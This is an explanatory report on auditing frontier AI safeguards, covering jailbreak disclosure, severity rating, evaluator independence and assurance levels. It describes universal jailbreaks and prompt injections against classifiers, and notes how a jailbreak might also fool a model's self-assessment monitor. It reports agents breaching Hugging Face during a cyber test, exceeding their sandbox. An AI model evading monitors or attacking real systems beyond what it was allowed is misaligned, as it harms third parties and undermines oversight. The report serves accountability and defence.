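Repeating a full audit after every small change would be impractical. Brundage and colleagues instead propose occasional deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, along with reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover settings and behaviour that can change overnight.

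Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated red-teaming system for its biological and chemical weapons classifiers. The company wanted the system to find at least as much as all its bug bounty participants combined, and declared this goal complete in October 2026 after comparing the system with bounties held between April and September. A system that good could attack the classifiers again after each update. However, Anthropic assessed its own success, and an automated attacker may keep missing the same weaknesses.

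Monitoring real use can also find misuse that no tester thought of. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a method in which Claude gives a short safety assessment of a conversation after each of its responses. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. They say that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

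The 78% measures agreement with another AI classifier, so it doesn't account for misuse that both systems miss. A jailbreak that gets Claude to treat a request as legitimate might also get it to rate the conversation as free of misuse. An outside auditor could test for this by running known jailbreaks from ordinary accounts, without warning the monitoring team, and counting how many the system flags.

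## How are findings reported, and what do developers do with them?

An audit finding can stall at any step between its discovery and its publication. In the invented chemical-weapon test, one of the twelve testers found a universal jailbreak. The auditor has to describe it to the developer in enough detail for engineers to reproduce it, without letting the method leak. The developer has to confirm that it works, decide how urgent it is and change the product in response. Someone should then attack the changed product, and the public should learn at least the outline of what happened.

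### Getting a finding confirmed

The auditor first assembles the evidence, which includes the exact messages, the model's responses, the date, the product's version and settings, and the graders' verdicts. The auditor should also record how many attempts failed. If a jailbreak works one time in five, an engineer who tries it three times will see only failures about half the time (0.8<sup>3</sup> = 51%). The engineer would need 14 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Without the success rate, the developer might close a valid report as impossible to reproduce.

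Software companies have handled reports of security flaws for decades. UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in September 2025, considers how well their methods would work for AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies want reports to be easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique ID. They also want developers to define clearly what counts as a success, and to address known weaknesses before inviting outsiders to find more. According to Professional Security, this advice draws partly on UK AISI's experience of judging Gray Swan's spring 2025 competition.

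A developer that receives reports on a similar scale to that competition has to work out which are genuine, which are duplicates and which need attention first. UK AISI and the NCSC warn that sorting reports this way could take a lot of work, and that having a disclosure programme doesn't automatically make a model safer.

### Rating its severity

AI companies have no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating combines scores on four criteria.

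| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The model does expert-level work or makes experts much faster |
| Breadth | The method works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
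| Discoverability | Finding it takes months, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The developer adds the scores to get a provisional level. It can raise that level, for example if no quick fix exists, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding gets a 0.

A jailbreak's rating can change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have been severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would rate 0. A rating can also rise if someone posts a secret jailbreak online, because its discoverability score goes up.

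Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools makes sense, but it could let companies discount a weakness that several models share. If five companies' models all gave the same dangerous help, each could point to the other four and say that its own jailbreak added little risk.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, complain that developers grade findings about their own products, often by unpublished criteria, and have a reason to play down the findings. They want published criteria that a biosecurity or hacking expert could apply, and a right of appeal to an independent expert. Neither is a neutral observer, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for OpenAI and other developers. But their criticism also covers FAR.AI's clients, which makes it less likely to be a sales pitch.

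### Four ways to report a jailbreak

What happens to a finding depends partly on how it reaches the developer.

| Channel | Who can use it | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted test | Assessors the developer hires | Deep access and direct contact with engineers | The contract may limit what the assessor can publish |
| Government institute | Staff of bodies such as UK AISI and US CAISI | Deep access, security expertise and repeated rounds of testing | The developer usually takes part voluntarily, and most details stay private |
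| Bug bounty | Outsiders who accept the programme's rules | Many people trying different attacks | The developer sets the scope and grades the findings |
| Unsolicited report | Anyone | It can reveal problems that no programme covers | It may never reach anyone who can act on it |

Anthropic says its bounties produce many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle attacks. But some people who find jailbreaks are unwilling to join a bounty programme. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and both require participants to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that Anthropic's terms require the company's consent before a researcher discloses a jailbreak, even one it has fixed. They also think the NDAs leave it unclear whether a researcher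 may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

Anthropic runs a more open programme for jailbreaks that get its model Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking. The programme doesn't pay, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, report it to other affected companies, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to government pressure over hacking rather than to the severity of the risk. That may be part of the explanation, but the case for secrecy is also stronger in biology, because companies can patch vulnerable software, while nothing comparable would protect people from a published method of making a pathogen.

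According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they run. Google directs users to reporting tools in its products, which have nowhere to describe a method and don't promise a response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is his own account of one report, and the company may have fixed the problem without telling him.

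Smaller companies aren't necessarily easier to contact. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of 264 companies had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

Outside researchers may also worry about legal risk, because trying to get harmful answers breaks most developers' usage rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a model's dangers might help someone sue the developer for negligence. They suggest that this gives developers a reason to ignore reports, but offer no direct evidence that any company has done so for that reason.

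### What cybersecurity can offer

Software researchers and companies settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The researcher reports a flaw privately and agrees to an embargo, a period of secrecy that often lasts a few months, while the company fixes the flaw. The researcher can publish when the embargo ends, so the company can't keep the flaw secret indefinitely. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American organisation, has received such reports, contacted the affected companies and helped to arrange the timing.

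This system works poorly for jailbreaks. A software engineer can often find the faulty code, correct it and send customers a patch. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that machine-learning vulnerabilities are harder to identify precisely, because data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes the model's behaviour. A developer may block the reported jailbreak but not a reworded version, leaving it unclear whether the flaw is fixed and whether publishing the method would be safe.

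The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models. A researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed, but telling all of them makes a leak more likely. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, describes universal jailbreaks as coordination problems rather than one company's bugs. It adds that, for models with public weights, the problem extends to fine-tuned copies that the original developer doesn't control.

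*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of this system for AI, with standard reports for many kinds of flaws, disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a way to send each report to everyone the flaw affects. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's existing process. Its success will depend on whether AI companies respond to the reports.

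Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse. It would accept reports all year, grade them by common criteria, notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once, and publish how long each fix took. Outsiders would no longer have to find the right person at each company. However, the clearinghouse's collection of working jailbreaks would be an obvious target for thieves, and a single careless recipient could leak a report.

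### What OpenAI and Anthropic fixed in 2025

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their work with UK AISI and US CAISI. These accounts are the fullest public record of developers responding to outside findings.

| Finding | Response | Time to fix | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chain of attacks that could take over ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI fixed it but didn't describe how | One business day | None reported |
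| Universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's biological-misuse monitoring | OpenAI improved the monitoring | Not given | OpenAI measured the monitoring against the jailbreaks UK AISI had found |
| Settings that let harmful material bypass OpenAI's moderation | OpenAI changed the product's configuration | Not given | UK AISI continued testing, but OpenAI gave no separate result |
| Prompt injections against Anthropic's classifiers | Anthropic patched the weaknesses | Not given | No separate result |
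| A universal jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations | Anthropic redesigned its safeguards | Not given | No separate result |
| A universal jailbreak that an automated system had improved | Anthropic was still using it to improve its safeguards | Not finished | – |

The one-day fix for ChatGPT Agent may be a poor guide to how quickly a developer can fix a jailbreak, because the attack relied partly on two conventional software flaws. Repairing either might have been enough to stop it. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections, but then found a way to combine them with an attack that hijacked the agent. If CAISI had reported the two flaws separately, OpenAI might reasonably have given both a low priority.

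UK AISI's repeated rounds of attack are better evidence about jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that UK AISI thought the full system had become substantially stronger by the end, but that fixing the individual findings hadn't ruled out universal attacks.

Anthropic also let the government testers attack several versions of its classifiers, before and after release, but didn't say how any particular fix performed. Both companies chose which findings to describe. NIST (2025) credited the work with "concrete security improvements" but referred readers to the companies' own posts for details, so its account is weak independent confirmation.

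### Choosing a fix

A developer can respond to a jailbreak at several points in the system. The times below are rough estimates because developers rarely publish how long their fixes took.

| Fix | Speed | What it is likely to stop | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update a filter | Days to weeks | The reported attack and others like it | The filter may block more harmless requests |
| Retrain the model | Weeks or longer | A wider range of attacks, if the training examples are varied enough | Other behaviour may change, so the developer has to test the model again |
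| Redesign the safeguards | Probably months | A whole class of attacks | It takes the most engineering work and may introduce new faults |
| Ban accounts | Minutes, once monitoring flags them | Attackers who set off many warnings | Someone with a working jailbreak may need only a few messages |
| Delay or withdraw the product | Immediate | Every attack that uses the product, while it is unavailable | Customers lose access, and the weakness remains |

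Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong answer to jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, saying that some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic's experience gives each side some support. The company patched the prompt injections but decided that the jailbreak that disguised harmful conversations needed a redesign.

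In response to an outside report, Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often than before.

A persistent attacker might eventually get past the classifier, but Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help. If that is right, retrying would achieve little. An outside tester would have to read those answers to check this claim.

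### How often do developers act?

Developers don't publish how many outside reports they receive, confirm and fix, so nobody outside the companies can say how often they act on them. In Gleave's experience, developers listen but dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables and don't promise to act. The public cases are too few and too unusual to estimate a rate from, but they include several outcomes.

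The suspension of Fable 5 is the clearest case of an outside finding taking a product off the market. Anthropic says that before the model's release on 9 June 2026, its own teams, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. Amazon researchers then got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

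Anthropic disputed the finding from the start. In a statement that Willison (2026) quoted, it said the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, and that other models could do the same things. It later reported that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. A finding with no capability gain would rate 0 on the severity scale Anthropic published soon after, yet this one kept the product offline for 19 days. Because Anthropic ran the comparison and drafted the scale, neither is independent evidence that the government overreacted.

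The Miami Herald reported that the government's CAISI tested and approved the new safeguards before the controls ended. Many findings don't lead to a test of the fix. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers considered both the new safeguards and the ones they replaced extremely strong. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

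OpenAI released GPT-5.5 after UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, although the institute couldn't check the final safeguards. In the model's system card, OpenAI says the final version blocked every confirmed high-severity jailbreak from separate campaigns by outside red-teamers. This shows that OpenAI followed up on those reports, but a skilled attacker might still find another jailbreak.

Fixing only the specific attacks that auditors report seems to leave a serious gap. According to a summary of the GPT-5.6 system card by Penligent, a security vendor, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI said it had reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI therefore released the model knowing that the general problem probably remained.

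OpenAI's reasoning about risk helps explain how a company can accept a finding and still release the model. For biological and chemical misuse, OpenAI says it is less concerned about a single answer getting past one layer of protection, because it expects an attacker to need help repeatedly and to meet refusals or bans along the way. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group draws on an internal report about the safeguards when making its recommendation, and parts of that report are too sensitive to publish. Outsiders can't tell how much weight the group gives to external findings.

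Other release decisions come from a company's own judgement, so they aren't evidence that it listens to auditors. For example, before launching Fable 5, Anthropic set the model's hacking filters so strictly that they blocked many more harmless requests than the filters on earlier models did. It also limited Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners.

Companies could make their response more predictable by saying in advance which findings would stop a release. Their published safety frameworks, which describe how they manage the most serious risks, rarely do this clearly. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most of the companies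 used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision.

These scores measure written promises, and a company with a vague framework may still act responsibly. But if the framework doesn't define a failed test, an auditor can't show the company has broken it. This could have legal consequences in California, where a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

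### What to publish and what to withhold

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a Canadian government department, recommends that evaluators be open by default and explain the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* has a similar list that also includes the resources available to the testers and the checks they made on the results.

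ISED also wants nearly all evaluations to include confidence intervals. In its example, a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may not really be better. The interval is much wider for a small red team. If one of 12 testers succeeds, it runs from about 0.2% to 38%.

Some details would help an attacker more than the public. ISED suggests withholding dangerous test material, attack methods and questions that could end up in a model's training data, and it distinguishes between what the public, trusted bodies and developers need to know. For the invented chemical-weapon test, an auditor might divide the information like this:

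| Information | Public | Trusted government bodies | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim, the attacker's skills, and the time and money allowed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Product version, settings and dates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How many testers succeeded, and after how long | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The auditor's financial ties to the developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether an outsider retested the fix | Yes | Yes | Yes |
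| The successful prompts and the model's answers | No | If they need them | Yes |
| Requests kept back for future tests | No | If they need them | No |

The developer needs the successful prompts to fix the problem, but it shouldn't get the requests the auditor is saving for the next test.

When auditors withhold their prompts, other researchers can't repeat the test or check whether the answers were really dangerous. A trusted government body can do some of this checking for them. Without such a check, readers have to rely on the auditor's description, and it can be hard to contradict a developer that disputes the finding.

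Auditors can report that a jailbreak exists without revealing how it works. The news that GPT-5.5 had a universal jailbreak, for example, gave attackers little they could use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want bounty programmes to let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable deadline. NDAs would still cover full prompts and harmful answers.

Publishing on a deadline is riskier for jailbreaks than for most software flaws, because even a general description could point attackers to a weakness that the developer has only partly fixed. If the developer never responds, the researcher could first alert a government institute and any other affected companies, then announce that the product failed, without saying how.

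## Who are the auditors, and how independent can they be?

A researcher can find a jailbreak with an ordinary account and announce it without the developer's help. A deeper audit usually needs a model that isn't public yet, a version with the filters off, or accounts the developer won't ban. Only the developer can supply these, and an auditor who displeases it may not get them next time.

| Auditor | Examples | Access | Who pays | Main pressure |
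|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | UK AISI, US CAISI | Voluntary agreements with developers, or published weights | Taxpayers | Developers can end the agreement, and politicians set priorities |
| Nonprofits | METR, SecureBio, Transluce | An agreement with each developer | Donors, grants and sometimes developers | They need developers to invite them back |
| Commercial firms | Gray Swan, Accenture | Contracts with developers | Developers and other clients | They may want more business from the same company |
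| Academics | University research groups | Mostly public products and published weights | Universities and research grants | They seldom see a model before release |
| Unsolicited researchers | Anyone with an account | The public product | Usually nobody | The developer can ban them or threaten to sue |

None of these groups is fully independent. A government institute doesn't need a developer's money, but it tests closed models under agreements that OpenAI describes as voluntary. Researchers who audit a model without being asked have no obligations to its developer, but they don't get special access either.

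Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, said that anyone with enough expertise has probably had contact with people at the AI companies. A rule against any connection to the companies would therefore exclude many qualified auditors.

### Four days with Astra

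OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, and then received only four business days. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that SecureBio helped to write, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary. SecureBio was measuring what Astra could do in biology, so this case is evidence of the terms evaluators accept but not of how well Astra's safeguards work.

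Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release.

The length of a test matters most when the auditors find nothing. Suppose a product has a universal jailbreak, and a red team has a 10% chance of finding it each day. The team would find it within four days 34% of the time and within 20 days 88% of the time. If the auditors initially thought there was a 50% chance that such a jailbreak existed, four days of finding nothing would lower that probability only to 40%, while 20 days would lower it to 11%.

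An evaluator could refuse such terms, but the company would then probably release the model without that evaluator's test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, says that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (AEF-1) in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page calls it "a standard and checklist", and evaluators adopt it voluntarily. AEF-1 has five main parts, and SecureBio has explained how it applies each of them.

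| Condition | How SecureBio applies it |
|---|---|
| Sufficient access and resources | It asks for a version close to the one customers will use and another without filters or safety fine-tuning. It tells readers if its access was inadequate. |
| Minimal conflicts of interest | It asks some companies to cover its costs, but never accepts money that depends on the results. It discloses any funding and doesn't let developers control its work. |
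| Analytic autonomy | It chooses the methods and controls the analysis and write-up. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information. |
| Transparent methods and results | It reports the tests, settings, results, model versions and time available. |
| Protection of sensitive information | It withholds dangerous details and protected intellectual property, and says whether this materially affects its conclusions. Developers can't remove a result because it is unfavourable. |

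SecureBio also takes precautions that AEF-1 doesn't require. It keeps some test tasks entirely private and compares a model's performance on them with its performance on the others. It gives developers only summary scores, so they can't train a model to pass particular tasks.

In the Astra case, AEF-1 let readers see how far the testing time had fallen short, but it didn't get SecureBio any more days. A voluntary standard could get evaluators more time only if enough of them refused to work below it, or if customers and governments discounted the results of audits that didn't meet it.

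### Conflicts without payment

METR doesn't take payment from AI companies or their employees, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its use of AI products without paying for all the computing "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". It works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees. NPR reports that METR has recently set up a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the skills it needs against potential bias.

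These disclosures are unusually frank, and they show that refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator independent. If a nonprofit's research depends on seeing models before release, losing that access could hurt it as much as losing a contract would hurt a company.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 misses many conflicts of this kind. The standard requires evaluators to state whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or who is discussing a job there, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

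Bak-Coleman's examples include an evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic who was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR and worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI. That report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention the researcher's earlier job. Bak-Coleman's evidence for the first case comes from METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have told readers more than the checklist required.

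AEF-1 also prohibits control by the developer under evaluation but doesn't expressly prohibit control by a rival. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. The public announcements don't establish that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could carry on with the assessment. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the rules of two American heart associations, which let someone with ties to a competing product join a panel's discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

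AEF-1 has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which could cover job talks and recent employment. But evaluators have to decide what is relevant, and they are probably poor judges of their own conflicts. Bak-Coleman makes a good case for more specific questions. The examples are weaker evidence of biased results, because they show that the connections existed, not that anyone softened a finding.

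### Auditors inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for a long period, ideally with much the same access as an employee. In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first such partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. NPR found that the press releases didn't mention this potential conflict of interest.

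A few days later, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter. The signatories want embedded evaluators to keep full editorial control and to have no "other significant commercial business" with the company they assess. They also object to frontier AI companies owning or governing evaluators, and to any payment that depends on the findings. Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools, so it doesn't meet these conditions unless that work is insignificant.

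A large consulting firm can survive without the evaluation contract more easily than a small nonprofit can, but it may have far more to lose if an unfavourable report damages the rest of its relationship with the client. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing its accounts. When signs of fraud appeared, they say, Andersen ignored them. This doesn't mean that Accenture will do the same, but it explains why the Forum's signatories want to keep consulting and auditing separate.

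OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire followed in November. Apollo is sending six people for four months and plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the omissions affect what readers can judge.

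Apollo faces a stricter limit on what it learns from OpenAI's employees, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that the company had switched off a monitor before a test, but Apollo had neither a log nor OpenAI's confirmation, it could report only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something that limited Apollo's conclusions.

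In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors and the work they will do, but agrees with other critics that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. The first assessments also focus on models during training and internal use, so the outsiders with the deepest access to OpenAI aren't trying to break the safeguards on its public products.

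Embedded evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for what it described as violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, the evaluators may hear less in interviews than their contract allows.

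### Four levels of assurance

An audit report should state how much confidence the auditor's access and time justify. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The costs below are their rough estimates.

| Level | Typical length | Main evidence | What it can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests of several model versions through an interface, plus the company's own statements | Differences between the company's documents and its practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
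| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Deeper access to models, internal records and interviews with staff | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to every model and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Checks on the computing hardware, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

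The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor relies on the company's word. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor would also repeat some of the company's internal tests and check records to see whether staff followed the release procedure. An AAL-3 auditor would watch major decisions as the company made them. AAL-4 is meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors, as a government might under an arms control treaty.

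The independence requirements also get stricter at higher levels. At AAL-1, auditors only need to make ordinary conflict-of-interest disclosures. At AAL-2, they must also have several sources of income and observe cooling-off periods, which are waiting times before someone can move between an AI company and an auditor. From AAL-3 up, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

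Brundage and colleagues placed the best practice of January 2026 at AAL-1. They thought AAL-2 might be achievable by mid-2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly in 2027 if significant investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

SecureBio had four days with Astra, less than the few weeks typical of even AAL-1. Apollo's assignment resembles AAL-2 in length and in access to staff and training data, but it covers a narrow set of claims, while an AAL-2 audit would also examine the company's wider practices.

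UK AISI's 2025 tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards don't fit neatly into the scheme either. They went beyond AAL-1 in some respects but weren't an audit of OpenAI as a whole. They probably revealed more about whether those safeguards held than a broader audit with a few days of red-teaming would have.

### When a test reaches real systems

To test whether an AI agent can hack, evaluators usually give it tools and a simulated target. If they haven't properly isolated the simulation from the internet, the agent may attack something real. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cyber evaluation. ITPro reports that the breach led to a series of admissions, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. California later sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach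 as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

The developers responded partly by restricting tests. Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access, and OpenAI said it would review how it handles outside requests for lowered safeguards. OpenAI also tightened controls on its own development of Astra. Its safety overview lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved versions of the model, and monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning.

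These precautions are sensible, but they make some audits harder. An outsider testing what a hijacked agent could do needs a capable model with real tools and few protections, which is the combination most likely to cause an accident. Tests of whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent should be easier to continue, because the model doesn't need an internet connection to answer.

The same incidents increased the demand for outside scrutiny. OpenAI signed its four agreements after those incidents, under political pressure. It may therefore let more outsiders examine its systems under its own supervision but become less willing to give them an unprotected model to attack elsewhere.

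### Protection for good-faith researchers

An auditor who has no contract with a developer may have to break its usage rules to test its safeguards. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits over good-faith testing, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from bans. Speakers at an October 2024 workshop organised by researchers at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence broadly agreed that outside evaluators need more of both protections, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024).

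Useful research can look exactly like an attack. At the workshop, Nicholas Carlini described research in which he made a model reveal personal information from its training data and extracted parts of a commercial model. A criminal might do the same things, and the developer can't tell from its logs what someone's motives are. If a safe harbour protected anyone who claimed to be a researcher, attackers would claim to be researchers too.

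Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbours, which would apply only to people who follow established best practices and would still leave someone liable for any harm. For jailbreaks, the conditions might include using only the researcher's own accounts, stopping once the weakness is clear, and reporting it privately. These conditions would suit experienced researchers, but someone who finds a jailbreak by accident might not learn of them until it was too late to meet them.

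A developer could offer much of this protection without waiting for a law, by promising not to sue and by setting aside accounts for testing. But its promise wouldn't bind prosecutors or other companies, and it might not stop subtler retaliation, such as leaving a critic out of the next round of tests. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024) reports that Deb Raji, who has worked as an auditor and researcher, told the same workshop that AI auditors lack protection against retaliation.

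### Should companies be able to choose?

The Frontier Model Forum argues for outside assessment "where appropriate" and would let the developer decide when it is most useful. A model far from any dangerous capability may need only a targeted check of the company's own tests, while one close to a threshold might also benefit from independent attacks. The Forum also says that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. If every model needed a full audit, the best assessors might spend much of their time on low-risk models.

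Another argument for leaving companies some privacy is that pressure to open internal assessments to outsiders could make companies less rigorous in examining themselves, as NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, warned in 2024. An engineer may describe a weakness more bluntly in a private memo than in one that a regulator will read. NTIA still thought self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, partly because companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would.

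In case-by-case arrangements, the developer chooses the assessor, the access and the schedule, and also benefits from a good result. It can offer four days instead of 20 because nothing requires it to offer more. Kokotajlo told NPR that correcting this imbalance would take laws that require third-party evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. The laws would need to specify the extent because a requirement only to hire an outsider could encourage companies to choose the least demanding one.

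Brundage and colleagues propose countering such shopping around with standard terms of engagement and a body that would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. They model this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American companies' accounts. They also suggest making audits a condition of selling AI to governments, which would give companies a commercial reason to accept audits even if they weren't mandatory for everyone.

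Funding is a separate problem. Koivula and Tlaie call the current funding of assessors "brittle and unsustainable" because many assessors are small and depend on the companies whose products they evaluate. They say research on financial auditing has found that such dependence biases results in management's favour. They prefer Germany's TÜV inspection system as a precedent. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect boilers, so no owner had to hire and pay their own inspector.

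The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body that would accredit and fund evaluators. Its summary describes safety claims as relying "entirely" on evaluations by companies or by assessors they select. This is overstated, since CAISI has tested Chinese models without their developers' involvement, but it is much closer to the truth for closed models before release.

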